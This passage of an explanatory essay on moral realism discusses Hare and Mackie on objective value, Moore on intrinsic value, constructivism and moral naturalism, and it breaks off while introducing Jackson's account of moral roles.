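# Moral realism and the claim that value is built into the universe

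## What it means to say that value is part of the world

Moral realism is the view that moral claims state facts and that some of them are true. Many realists add that these facts are stance-independent, meaning that they don't depend on anyone's attitudes, beliefs or agreements, actual or idealised. The subject belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and what, if anything, they are about. Some of the Greek sophists doubted that values were objective, as Hobbes and Hume did much later, while Plato, Kant and Henry Sidgwick held that they were. People express the realist's idea in everyday speech when they say that something has "innate" value, or that an act is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. Philosophers often put it as the claim that value is part of the fabric of the world. Two Oxford philosophers, R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, disagreed over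 whether that claim means anything.

### Hare's two worlds

Hare (1972), in *Nothing Matters*, tells of an eighteen-year-old Swiss guest, cheerful and religious, who found a copy of Camus's *L'Étranger* by his bed. One morning the boy, who had never smoked, asked for cigarettes, shut himself in his room and came down only for silent meals. He had concluded that nothing mattered. As Kahane retells the story in *If Nothing Matters*, Hare asked him what we use the word "matters" to do. Hare's answer was that it expresses concern, and that concern is always somebody's. The boy admitted that he was concerned about many things, and Hare reports that the crisis was then over.

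Hare uses a thought experiment to extend this treatment to value in general. He compares a world that has values objectively built into its fabric with one in which those values have been annihilated. People in both worlds go on caring about the same things. Hare thought the only possible answer to the question of how the two worlds differ was "None whatever".

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie sets out Hare's preliminary arguments that objectivists and subjectivists do not really differ, and then replies to them. Suppose one person says that an act is wrong and another says that it is not. The objectivist will say that they contradict each other. The subjectivist agrees that the second speaker has negated what the first one said, and Hare saw no difference between contradicting and negating. The objectivist will add that one of them must be mistaken. But Hare held that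 calling a judgement mistaken only negates it, and the subjectivist also has to negate one of the two judgements. The objectivist calls the response to the act a moral intuition and the subjectivist calls it an attitude of disapproval, but Hare took these to be two names for the same activity.

Mackie concedes that people could value things in the same way in both worlds. He thinks this shows only that judgements about what is right or wrong need not depend on a view about the status of such judgements. The worlds still differ, because in the first something "backs up and validates" some of people's concerns and in the second nothing does. He compares Hare to a positivist who sees no difference between a world of material things and a world like Berkeley's, which contains only minds and their ideas, because people could have the same experiences in both. Anyone who isn't persuaded by the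 positivist's argument therefore has no reason to accept Hare's.

Mackie's other reply is that Hare considered only people who already had concerns, not how people acquire them. In the world with objective values, a slaveholder could come to oppose slavery merely by finding something out. In the world without them, he could learn any number of facts about slavery, but his opposition would have to come from a change in his feelings, which eighteenth-century writers would have called passion or sentiment.

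This seems to explain the difference better than the word "validates" does, since it gives the two conversions different explanations. It may not satisfy someone who shares Hare's puzzlement. The two slaveholders could have the same experiences and describe them in the same words, and a person who cannot see what an objective value would be will not see how one could explain a change of mind. Mackie answers that this puzzlement, if genuine, counts against the existence of objective values, not against the question of whether they exist. A reviewer of his book in The New York Review of Books agreed, and added that for many people, losing the belief that morality rests on something more than human attitudes is as profound as losing belief in God.

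Hare's own position may be hard to live by. Hauskeller (2017) points out that Hare ends his essay by urging readers to learn to prize things whose true value only those who have fought for them can see, which sounds like a remark about the things rather than about Hare. Hare could reply that "true value", too, expresses his concern. He can always reply this way, which is partly why the dispute is so hard to settle by looking at how people talk.

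### The main positions

Kahane uses the Swiss guest to distinguish three responses to the claim that nothing matters. Hare thought the boy had misunderstood the word "matters". Derek Parfit, a defender of objective value, thought the boy was mistaken about the world, because some things, such as suffering, really do matter. Mackie's work suggests that Parfit could be right about what the word means while Hare is right about what the world contains, in which case the boy was correct that nothing matters.

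The same options exist for a moral claim such as "slavery is wrong". This claim is about wrongness rather than goodness, but Mackie used "value" as a catch-all that also covers duty and obligation (Berker 2019, *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*).

Non-cognitivism is the view that moral claims express attitudes and do not state facts. Richard Joyce describes several versions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*. For A. J. Ayer, "slavery is wrong" amounts to saying "Slavery!!" in a disapproving tone. This translation does not contain the word "wrong", so the question of whether there is a property of wrongness does not arise. Rudolf Carnap interpreted the sentence as a disguised command, "Do not keep slaves", and Hare restricted this to commands that the speaker is willing to apply to every relevantly similar case. The best-known difficulty for non-cognitivism,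 the Frege-Geach problem, is that moral sentences also occur inside longer ones. Someone who says "if slavery is wrong, then helping a slave-catcher is wrong" has not expressed disapproval of anything, but the sentence can still be a premise in a valid argument.

Error theorists think that "slavery is wrong" ascribes a property to slavery, but that nothing has that property, so the claim is untrue. Joyce compares this to an atheist's view of "God loves you". Error theorists are not thereby committed to saying that slavery is permissible, because they think that claim is untrue for the same reason. Mackie coined the term "error theory", and most philosophers treat him as its model defender because he argued that objective values would be too strange and that moral opinion varies too much. Berker disputes this and denies that Mackie was any kind of moral nihilist.

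Minimal moral realists reject both non-cognitivism and error theory. They hold that "slavery is wrong" is a factual claim and that it is true. Robust moral realists add that this fact is stance-independent, so slavery would still be wrong if everyone, including slaves, came to approve of it. Joyce, who credits the distinction to Gideon Rosen, illustrates stance-independence with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but its price of $1,000 depends on what people think. Robust realists hold that the wrongness of slavery is like the diamond's composition in this respect. Constructivists are minimal realists but not robust ones, because they hold that slavery is wrong because a suitable point of view or procedure, such as the choice of fully rational agents, would condemn it.

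Philosophers do not agree about which of these views deserves the plain name "moral realism". Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), uses it for the minimal view, while Joyce reserves it for the robust one. Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, divides the ground more finely, into claims that a person can accept one at a time:

- "Slavery is wrong" is true or false independently of anyone's attitude to that claim (semantic realism).
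- It describes a moral fact (ontological realism).
- That fact does not consist in what anyone's attitudes are or would be (metaphysical realism).
- The fact has authority over the slaveholder whatever he happens to want (normative realism).

At least the metaphysical claim must be true of Hare's first world. If the wrongness of slavery consisted only in the fact that rational agents would condemn it, value would not be built into the fabric of the world. The kind of independence from minds this requires is less clear than it looks, because the wrongness of slavery surely has something to do with the suffering of slaves, and suffering is mental.

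### What objectivity is not

Mackie warns against confusing objectivity with several other things, including agreement. If everyone condemned slavery, its wrongness would be intersubjective, meaning that people's attitudes coincide, but this could happen just as easily in a world without objective values. Objectivity also doesn't imply agreement, since people can be wrong about facts.

Being willing to universalise a judgement does not commit someone to objective values either. An abolitionist may condemn slavery in every relevantly similar case, including one in which he would be the owner with a fortune to lose, and still regard his condemnation as only something he does. Objective values, however, would imply universal judgements, because they would presumably belong to kinds of acts, so true reports of them would apply to every act of the same kind.

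Mackie thought it was a subtler mistake to confuse belief in objective values with descriptivism, the view that moral words have purely descriptive meaning, with no element of commending or directing. A statement can be purely descriptive without being about anything objective. Berkeley, for example, could accept that talk of tables is purely descriptive, although he thought tables were ideas in minds. A philosopher can also believe in objective values without being a descriptivist. Plato thought that the Form of the Good was an eternal reality outside any mind, and that knowing it was enough to move a person to pursue it, which is why he was prepared to trust his philosopher-kings with unchecked power. Kant and Sidgwick also thought of value as both objective and action-directing. Mackie called this combination, in which value is both part of the world and a demand on how to act, objective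 prescriptivity.

The distinction exposes a weak point in Hare's 1992 lecture *Objective Prescriptions*, in which he agreed with Mackie that there are no objective prescriptions. Hare argued that a statement of fact cannot by itself guide action. "The door is locked" does so only when joined to a prescription, such as an instruction not to try locked doors. This argument works if "objective" means "merely factual", as Hare took it to. But Plato would have denied that the Good is merely factual in that sense, so the argument does not refute him without a further reason to think that no fact could be like the one he described.

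Joyce adds that moral rules can be objective without being the same for everyone. For example, someone might believe that different castes have different duties and that this is just how the universe is. That person would be both a relativist and a robust realist.

### Why calling a moral claim true does not settle the matter

Asking whether it is true that slavery is wrong does not identify realists, because Hare, who was not a realist, would also say yes. He held that moral statements can be true or false and that people can know which they are, and in the 1992 lecture he said he got "extremely cross" with those who classed him as a non-cognitivist.

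What makes such a position possible is minimalism about truth, the view that to call a claim true is only to assert it again. Some philosophers extend the treatment to other notions that seemed to separate realists from their opponents. Akhlaghi (2023), in *The Problems of Creeping Minimalism*, lists the principles involved, which for the present example come out as follows:

- "Slavery is wrong" is true if and only if slavery is wrong.
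- "Slavery is wrong" expresses a belief if and only if it is capable of being true or false.
- Slavery has the property of being wrong if and only if "slavery is wrong" is true.
- "Slavery is wrong" represents slavery as wrong if and only if its truth-condition is that slavery is wrong.

A realist can accept all of these principles. The minimalist adds that there is nothing more to truth, belief, properties or representation than the principles contain. A non-cognitivist who disapproves of slavery can then say that slavery is wrong, that this is true, that it is a moral belief and that slavery has the property of wrongness, without committing to anything beyond the original disapproval. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have built theories of this kind, and Blackburn calls his programme quasi-realism. A quasi-realist can even say that slavery would be wrong if everyone approved of it, which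 sounds like robust realism.

As minimalism spreads, the two sides seem to hold the same view, a difficulty that Jamie Dreier named "creeping minimalism" in 2004. According to Golub's *Metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism part 2*, Dreier's remedy is to look at how each side explains what it is to believe that slavery is wrong. Realists mention moral facts and properties, whereas expressivists (modern non-cognitivists) mention only desire-like attitudes. Sayre-McCord considers a related proposal, that realists are those who give moral properties a fundamental role in explanations, but doubts that it matches what the two sides have been arguing about.

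The more direct remedy is to distinguish a thin sense of "true" from a richer one, such as correspondence with reality, and to define realism by the richer sense. Akhlaghi argues that no version of this remedy can satisfy everyone, because many minimalists deny that the richer sense is intelligible. That seems right, but it is less damaging to realists than it sounds. They can still say what they mean, and an opponent who claims not to understand them is in much the same position as Hare, who claimed not to understand the objectivity of values.

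### Four readings of built-in value

Realists who intend the richer sense still have to say what kind of thing they think is part of the world. The phrase "fabric of the universe" covers several quite different claims, and the reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that such talk tends to obscure what counts as objectivity.

The claim that value is part of the world may mean that value is a natural property, one that the sciences study or that people know through experience. The wrongness of slavery, for example, might consist in the human needs it thwarts. The claim may instead mean that value is a non-natural property, neither identical with any natural properties nor fully made up of them. Or the built-in element may be a moral law, a general principle that helps to explain why slavery and other particular acts are wrong. This is closer to what Joyce has in mind when he speaks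 of rules of conduct "somehow written into the fabric of the universe". The most ambitious reading is that the universe exists because it is good that it should exist.

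## Intrinsic value, final value and independence from minds

Saying that something has innate value could mean that its value comes entirely from its own nature (intrinsic value), that it is worth caring about for its own sake (final value), or that its value does not depend on minds. Philosophers long treated intrinsic and final value as the same thing. Independence from minds can mean that value could exist in a universe without minds, or only that nobody's attitudes make things valuable. Robust realists need only the second claim.

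### Moore's definition of intrinsic value

G. E. Moore suspected that people who insist on the objectivity of goodness usually want more than objectivity. In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (1922), he gave the example of a theory that one type of human being is "better" than another if evolution tends to increase its numbers and reduce the other's. The theory is objective, but opponents of subjectivism would dislike it as much as they dislike subjectivism, because under other circumstances or laws of nature, evolution might favour the other type, and the same people would be worse instead of better.

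Moore concluded that people who reject subjective accounts of goodness really want goodness to be intrinsic. He meant that whether a thing is good, and how good it is, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". Anything exactly like a good thing must therefore be equally good, even in a universe with different causal laws, just as an exact copy of a yellow patch would still be yellow there. Moore thought this necessity was stronger than causal necessity, but he could not see how to derive it from logic and admitted that he did not know what kind of necessity it was.

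Moore also held that a thing's goodness depends entirely on its intrinsic properties but is not itself one of them. A complete description of a yellow patch has to mention that it is yellow, but one could describe a state of mind completely without mentioning that it is good. Moore admitted that he could not explain how goodness differs from intrinsic properties in this way. He did not consider right and wrong intrinsic at all, though he thought they had a fixed relation to a kind of value that is intrinsic.

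Moore thought that a thing could never change its intrinsic value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, disagree. Theseus's ship could have been a different colour and still been the same ship, so if its intrinsic value depends on its colour, that value could have been different too. They suspect that Moore's fondness for colour patches as examples misled him, since it is natural to think that a patch has its colour essentially.

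Moore's claim that intrinsic value is always objective faces a more serious problem. He argued that no feeling could be the source of intrinsic value, because an exact copy of a thing that pleases someone might exist in a universe without that person. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, offered a counterexample: the idea that human beings have value because they value themselves. A person alone in the universe could still have this value, so it is intrinsic, but it is not objective because it depends on her attitude. It also seems to satisfy Moore's definition of intrinsic value, since an exact copy of a person who values herself would also value herself. Value can also be objective without being intrinsic. For instance, happiness might be good only when a person deserves it, even though whether she deserves it is not up to anyone. Moral realism therefore does not require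 intrinsic value, and proving that something has intrinsic value would not prove realism true.

### The two unseen worlds

Moore made his best-known case for value outside minds before he gave his definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* traces the case to *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he proposed to find out what is good in itself by imagining it in complete isolation. Henry Sidgwick had held that only states of consciousness pass such a test. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever seen or ever could see, one full of mountains, rivers and sunsets and the other a single heap of filth. He still thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that anyone who could produce one of the two would have a reason to choose the beautiful one. He granted that it would be better still with people in it to enjoy it.

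It is hard to know how much weight to give this intuition, because a reader who pictures an unseen sunset pictures how it would look, and may be responding to the imagined view. Moore himself wrote later in the same book that beauty on its own has little value and perhaps none. By the chapter *Intrinsic Value* in his *Ethics* (1912), he had moved close to Sidgwick's position, and thought that every intrinsic good seems to involve both feeling and some other kind of consciousness.

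He could change his mind about this without concluding that beauty doesn't matter, because he believed that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. A real sunset might have no value by itself and still make a person's admiration of it more valuable than the same admiration of an imaginary one. This may best explain why the beautiful world seems better, since its beauty would add a great deal of value if anyone were there to admire it.

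Korsgaard (2025), in *The Natural History of the Good*, goes further than Sidgwick and argues that everything good must be good for someone. If she is right, neither world contains anything good, because there is no one in either for it to be good for. In 1903, Moore instead explained "good for" in terms of "good", holding that "good for her" can only mean that something is simply good and is located in her life. He argued that if goodness is a simple property, a thing cannot have it from one person's point of view and lack it from another's, any more than it can be square for one person and not for another. But someone who begins from "good for" would deny his assumption that goodness is a simple property.

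### Valuing things for their own sake

Christine Korsgaard's influence on the subject began with *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983. She complained that philosophers usually contrast intrinsic value with instrumental value, the value of a means to an end, and argued that this mixes up two questions. The first is where a thing's value comes from. The value is intrinsic if it comes from the thing itself and extrinsic if it comes from somewhere else. The second is whether people value the thing for its own sake (as an end) or as a means to something else.

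Her examples include mink coats. People who long for one would not swap it for a plastic parka that kept them warmer, so they do not want it only as a means. But a mink coat would be worth very little in a world where nobody felt the cold and furs had no social meaning. Its value is therefore extrinsic, even though people value it as an end.

Langton accepts the idea but thinks Korsgaard's list of options is too short. A man may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, rather than for its own sake or for its effects. Penicillin was useful for thousands of years before anyone knew about it, so instrumental value is a way for things to have value, not only a way for people to value them.

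The example that philosophers discuss most comes from Shelly Kagan's *Rethinking intrinsic value* (1998). It is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, the 1863 order that declared slaves in the rebel states free. Although the pen no longer has a use, Kagan suggests that it is reasonable to value it for its own sake, and that "the world is richer for the existence of the pen". The pen has this value because of its history. An exact copy would lack it, so the value cannot be intrinsic in Moore's sense. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen make the same point about a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, and mention a wilderness that is valuable because humans have never touched it.

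Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, denies that the pen has final value. His argument is short:

- If the pen is valuable for its own sake, that is because it was the instrument of emancipation.
- Being the instrument of emancipation makes it valuable only because emancipation was good.
- So the pen is valuable because something else is, and value of this kind is second-hand.

Tucker thinks Diana's dress is in the same position, since it would lose its appeal if she had been a villain. He proposes that such things have sentimental value instead.

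Kagan could reply that what explains a thing's value need not be what people value when they value it. For example, a curator who looks after the pen is not looking after emancipation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) leaves room for this reply by allowing that being a means to something could give an object value in its own right. Tucker would say that this stretches "in its own right" too far, and he may be right about the pen. The wilderness is a harder case for him, because being untouched is a relation to human beings but does not obviously get its importance from the value of anything else. If even one example like this succeeds, final value and intrinsic value are different.

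Green (1996), in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, observes that environmentalists who speak of intrinsic values in nature usually mean values that are not merely instrumental to human ends. That is a claim about final value. It doesn't imply that a forest would be just as valuable in a different place or with a different history, and it leaves open whether the forest would have any value if there were no minds.

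### The last man

The environmental philosopher Richard Routley devised the standard test of whether nature has value apart from human interests in his 1973 paper *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?* He imagined the last man on Earth, who knows that no one will come after him and sets about destroying every living thing he can, painlessly if possible. The man harms no other person, so he does nothing wrong under the principle that people may do as they like as long as they don't harm others. Routley expected readers to think the man does act wrongly, and concluded that Western ethics had left something out.

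The story is weaker evidence for value without minds. Many of the victims are animals, which have minds, so suppose instead that only plants and canyons are left, and that the man spends his last hour setting charges that will go off after his death. Many people will still feel that he shouldn't, but they might be judging the man, who seems spiteful or at least very insensitive to beauty, rather than the value of what he destroys.

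One can also accept that the canyon has value after his death and still trace that value to attitudes. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen distinguish the features that make a thing good from whatever gives those features their importance. They compare this to chess, where a move's legality depends on the move and the position on the board, but only because people adopted certain conventions. Similarly, someone might think that the canyon is valuable for its size and colour, and that these count because people prefer canyons that have them. People can have preferences now about a world in which they no longer exist. On this view, the canyon would keep its value after everyone was gone, but would owe it to attitudes people had while they were alive.

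So even someone who is sure that the last man destroys something valuable has not yet become a robust realist.

### Stance-independence

A robust realist can hold that the badness of pain depends on minds but not on anyone's disapproval. Without minds there would be no pain, and so none of its badness. But suppose that everybody in the world, including a man with a terrible headache, belongs to a sect that teaches that pain is good. A robust realist will say that his headache is still bad.

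Robust realism requires only this second kind of independence, which psychological facts also have. There would be no depression without minds, but whether a particular person is depressed does not depend on what she or anyone else believes about it. A realist who thinks that only experiences are good or bad can therefore be as robust a realist as one who agrees with Moore about the unseen worlds. The same distinction answers the worry that the wrongness of slavery cannot be independent of minds because suffering is mental.

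An opponent may object that a sensation is pain only if the sufferer dislikes it, so its badness depends on an attitude. The realist can agree that dislike is part of pain. The dislike would then be part of what is bad, but it would be a separate question whether anyone's attitudes make it bad. Consent is similar. Borrowing a neighbour's bicycle may be wrong only because she objects, but the principle that people should respect such objections may not depend on anyone's accepting it. Robust realists need some moral standards to be independent in this way, but those standards can still refer to attitudes.

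Krister Bykvist imagines a world with happy egrets but no one to welcome their happiness, an example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This world contains minds but no valuers, since nobody in it is in a position to judge that the egrets' happiness is good. Bykvist uses the case against the theory that being good is the same as being a fitting object of a favourable attitude. The egrets' happiness seems good, but nobody can welcome it, because one can welcome only what is actually the case and this world by definition contains no welcomers.

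The table applies the distinctions to four cases.

| Case | Does its value depend only on its own nature? | Does it matter for its own sake? | Could it have this value if there had never been minds? | Is the value independent of anyone's stance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain (bad) | Yes, on most accounts | Yes | No | Yes, according to robust realists |
| An unseen canyon | Yes if its beauty is what counts, no if what counts is that no one has touched it | Yes, if it has value apart from its uses | Disputed | Disputed |
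| Lincoln's pen | No, it depends on the pen's history | Disputed | No, because its history involves people | Disputed |
| A banknote | No | No | No | No |

A banknote's value is not intrinsic, final or independent of minds, because the note is worth only what people will accept it for. As Langton says, a miser who loves it for its own sake is foolish. Those who deny that value is stance-independent do not have to think that the badness of pain is as conventional as the value of a banknote, because they have more careful ways to connect value with attitudes.

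### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro defines piety as what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro chooses the first answer. Socrates then points out that an act is god-loved because the gods love it. If being pious and being god-loved were the same thing, the gods would love pious acts because they love them, which explains nothing. So even if the gods love all and only pious acts, being pious is not the same thing as being loved by the gods.

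Langton tests whether value is objective with a version of the Euthyphro question that asks about anyone's approval instead of the gods' love. She compares an umpire who calls "Out!" with a boss who says it to an employee. The umpire is trying to report what has already happened on the field and may get it wrong, whereas the employee is out because the boss says so. Objectivists think people who judge that something is good are like the umpire.

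The view that things are good because people care about them has much in its favor. It explains why goodness matters to people. Korsgaard found Moore's alternative, that a thing could be good even if nobody took any interest in it, obscurely metaphysical. The view also allows moral claims to be true and people to agree about them. If value depends instead on a god's approval, it is even independent of everything human beings feel and choose, and Langton concedes that many would count this as objective enough.

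Realists reply that approval needs reasons. If the gods have no reason to love kindness more than cruelty, their love is arbitrary, and it is unclear why it should make kindness good. If they have a reason, such as what cruelty does to its victims, that reason would seem to make cruelty bad without their help. Langton adds the real case of Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian reader of Kant who wrote to him in 1791 after the end of a love affair, and later described a "vast emptiness" inside her and all around her. She wanted nothing, not even happiness. If happiness is good only because people choose it, it had no value for Maria, but most people would think that happiness would have been good for her.

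A defender of the approval view can answer that Maria was ill, and that the response she would have had in a better state is the one that counts. The defender then has to specify which responses count in general, and the comparison with colour is one attempt to do so.

### The comparison with colour

In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), John McDowell replied that Mackie had in effect modelled objective value on shape, which philosophers call a primary property because one can understand it without mentioning how things look or feel to anyone. McDowell suggested colour as a better model. To be red is, roughly, to be such as to look red to people with normal sight in ordinary light, so no one can explain redness without mentioning experience. But a ripe tomato is still red in the dark, when no one can see it, and a person who calls it green is mistaken.

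If value is like this, it is real in an ordinary sense. An unseen canyon could be beautiful because it would move people who looked at it. People could overlook value, argue about it and train themselves to see it better. They would be perceiving something in the world, although only creatures with a certain sensibility can perceive it.

McDowell himself pointed out a limit to the comparison. Red things merely cause a certain experience in normal observers, whereas valuable things are supposed to merit a response. A dangerous animal merits fear, and a person who feels none has failed to appreciate something, even if nobody else would feel any either.

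Realists base an objection on this difference. Suppose we drop "merit" and say that cruelty is bad because it tends to horrify normal people. Then if human nature changed so that cruelty delighted everyone, cruelty would become good. The parallel result for colour is much easier to accept. If everyone's eyes changed so that grass looked red, it might be right to say that grass had become red. One could avoid the result for cruelty by judging every situation by the responses people actually have now. But the horror would still explain the badness, and realists think the explanation runs the other way. Suppose instead that we keep "merit". Realists will then ask what makes cruelty merit horror. If the answer is what cruelty does to people, the horror no longer seems necessary to explain why cruelty is bad.

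McDowell thought that neither the value nor the response comes first, because no one who entirely lacks the relevant sensibility can say what makes cruelty horrifying. That may be true of how people learn about cruelty, but it is less clearly true of what makes cruelty bad, which is what robust realists care about. His view is perhaps best classed as realism, but not of the robust kind.

### Constructivism

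Constructivists replace the responses of normal people with the verdicts of a specially designed point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral realism lists several candidates, including the points of view of fully rational agents, impartial spectators and ideal observers. John Rawls, whose version is the most familiar, asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. Even a slaveholder would then reject slavery, because he might turn out to be a slave.

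Constructivism improves considerably on theories that base value on people's actual approval. For constructivists, slavery would be wrong even if everyone endorsed it. And because the constructivist procedure only draws out commitments people already have, constructivists can explain why its results matter to those people without adding anything strange to the world.

In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, Korsgaard presents one of the most ambitious accounts of what makes ends good, a "rationalist" alternative to both subjectivism, which explains good ends by some psychological state, and Moore's objectivism. The central argument, as Langton quotes it, is that people who regard their actions as rational must regard their ends as good. In doing so, they credit themselves with a power to confer goodness on what they choose, and they must credit everyone else with the same power and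 so with the same worth. Korsgaard later added that people confer value even on themselves.

Langton doubts every step of the argument. A person may think her ends are good because she has discovered that they are, not because she made them so. It also does not follow that whatever confers value must have it, since people who paint things blue need not be blue, and chicken manure produces good roses without sharing their goodness.

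Other realists object to constructivism as such. They think that moral truth sets the standard for people's commitments, so a theory that builds the truth out of those commitments is no longer about moral truth. The objection is strongest against the choice of procedure. Rawls's choosers do not know their own place in society because it would be unfair if they did. But fairness is a moral standard, so a procedure that relies on it did not create it. A constructivist could leave fairness out and ask only what follows consistently from each person's own values. Then a Caligula who values only the torture of others, and who makes no errors of fact or logic, would have no reason to stop torturing them.

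Some constructivists accept this conclusion about Caligula. Korsgaard's argument is meant to avoid it. If she is right, anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to valuing other people, so Caligula is contradicting himself. But if any step that Langton questions is invalid, he may be consistent, and anyone who still believes he has a reason to stop will have to find that reason outside his own commitments.

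## Value as a natural property

What torture does to its victims may be a reason against it. Their pain, fear and injuries are facts that a doctor could describe and that don't depend on anyone's approval. Moral naturalists think that moral facts are of this kind, and that goodness and wrongness are natural properties.

The view appeals to people who believe that everything that exists is natural and that some acts really are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) describes it as perhaps the most popular position in metaethics today. It was deeply unpopular for much of the twentieth century, largely because of an argument Moore published in 1903.

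### Moore's open question argument

Moore's own statement of the argument in *Principia Ethica* is hard to follow, as he later admitted. The version that philosophers now discuss goes as follows, with "good means pleasant" as the example:

1. If "good" meant "pleasant", anyone who understood both words would know that pleasant things are good, just as anyone who understands "bachelor" knows that bachelors are unmarried.
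2. But people who understand both words can still wonder whether something pleasant is good.
3. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
4. The same goes for every other word or phrase that names a natural property.
5. If no such word or phrase means the same as "good", then goodness is not a natural property.
6. So goodness is not a natural property.

The second premise is easy to accept. A person could admit that Caligula enjoys his evenings and still ask whether there is anything good about that enjoyment. Someone who asked whether a triangle has three sides, by contrast, would only show that they don't know what a triangle is.

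Critics have attacked nearly every other step. They object to the first that a correct definition may be hard to recognise, since no analysis could teach anybody anything if every correct one were obvious. William Frankena replied in 1939 that the argument begs the question, since people who sincerely take "pleasant" to define "good" will not find the question open. This reply seems weaker, because those people would still have to explain why so many competent speakers do find it open. The fourth step generalises from a handful of examples, such as "satisfies a desire we desire to have" and "conforms to the rules in force in our society". Stephen Finlay points out that if "good" has one correct analysis, then infinitely many others are wrong, so we should expect a long run of failures.

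Most philosophers nevertheless think Moore showed that moral words can't be defined in natural terms. They doubt the fifth step, that this tells us anything about moral properties.

### Water and H2O

A person can know what "water" and "H2O" mean and still wonder whether the water in her glass is H2O. The question is open in Moore's sense, even though water is H2O. Chemists discovered this by experiment, not by reflecting on the word. *Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord 2013) gives another example, the morning star and the evening star, which turned out to be the same celestial body. In these cases, people have two concepts of one thing. Moore's argument may therefore show that the concepts of goodness and pleasure differ without showing that goodness and pleasure are different properties.

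Parfit tried to revive the argument. He reasoned that if goodness were pleasure, "this is good" and "this is pleasant" would contain the same information, so saying that the two go together would be trivial, which it isn't. Naturalists answer that by this standard, "water is H2O" would be trivial too.

If asked which natural property goodness is, a naturalist such as Nicholas Sturgeon could reply that it is just goodness, and that we happen to have no other word for it. This reply is coherent, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what to look for.

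The comparison with water shows that naturalism is possible, not that it is likely. Chemists had a rough description of what they were looking for, the clear, tasteless stuff that fills rivers and falls as rain, and they had evidence that H2O fit it. Naturalists need a similar description and similar evidence in ethics, and their proposals differ mainly in what they offer for each.

### Goodness as pleasure

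The simplest proposal identifies goodness with pleasure. Philosophers use it as an example more often than they believe it, but views of this general kind have defenders. Sharon Rawlette, for instance, bases moral realism on conscious experience in *The Feeling of Value* (2020). If goodness were pleasure, value would exist wherever a creature felt pleasure. It would also be stance-independent, because a headache hurts whatever the sufferer believes about the value of pain.

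This would not make goodness any less real. If goodness is pleasure, a philosopher who thinks pleasure is a basic part of reality has to say the same about goodness.

Caligula's enjoyment of torturing people is a problem for hedonists, who have to say that the enjoyment is good, though his victims' pain outweighs it. Anyone who thinks the enjoyment makes matters worse will want to identify value with a natural property other than pleasure.

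### Goodness as something like health

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) suggests that goodness is a cluster of human goods that sustain one another. Friendship, for example, makes cooperation easier, and people who cooperate successfully often become friends and have more security to pursue other things they need. Views of this sort are known as Cornell realism because Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink were all working or studying at Cornell University when they developed them.

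Cornell realists compare goodness to health. Healthy people do not all look alike, and rosy cheeks are only a sign of health. Doctors recognise health by its causes, such as food and water, and by its effects, such as energy and long life. An alien with a different body could be healthy too. Similarly, a kept promise and a nourishing meal may both be good even if they have nothing physical in common.

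Boyd acknowledges that moral reasoning looks like a way of tidying up prejudices rather than discovering facts, because people start from moral assumptions and adjust them until they fit together. He replies that scientists also rely on existing theories to decide what their instruments measure, and revise their measurement procedures as the theories improve. Boyd argues that this works because the theories were approximately true to begin with. The parallel helps only if people's moral assumptions were also roughly true to begin with, which a sceptic won't grant.

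If Boyd is right, value exists in the world the way health does, as a complex condition with causes and effects. He says that moral truth is "largely independent" of moral opinion. A robust realist can accept the qualification "largely", since opinions can affect people's health without determining who is ill.

Mutual support alone cannot make Boyd's cluster good, because poverty, illness and fear also tend to sustain one another. The cluster presumably differs from these in that it meets human needs, but someone who accepts this can still ask why needs should matter morally.

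### Railton's informed adviser

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) begins with what is good for a particular person. His example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels terrible and does not realise that he is dehydrated. Lonnie-Plus, an imaginary version of Lonnie who knows everything about his condition, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie. Railton calls this kind of value "objective, though relational". It is relational because other things may be good for other people, and objective because Lonnie can be wrong about what is good for him.

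Railton then defines moral rightness by a standard that takes everyone's interests equally into account. He thinks this standard helps to explain events. For example, a society that ignores some of its members' interests may be more prone to revolution, so its injustice can be part of the reason a revolution happens.

Whether value remains stance-independent depends on why the fluids are good for Lonnie. If they are good for him because Lonnie-Plus would want him to have them, their value rests on an attitude, though an idealised one, and Railton is not a robust realist. But Railton says that Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to have the fluids because they are in Lonnie's interest. Their value then lies in facts about Lonnie and his circumstances, and what Lonnie-Plus would want is only evidence of it.

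This also seems to help with Don Loeb's objection that a person who knew everything might be very unlike the rest of us, perhaps even mad or suicidal. A mad adviser would be a faulty detector and would not change what was good for Lonnie. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if the adviser's wishes don't make the fluids good for Lonnie, Railton still has to say what does.

### Jackson's moral roles

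Frank Jackson, in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), thinks philosophers gave up too early on defining moral words. He begins with water. If we collect what people would say about water on reflection, such as that it falls as rain, and replace the word "water" with X throughout, the result describes a role, and chemists can look for whatever fills it.

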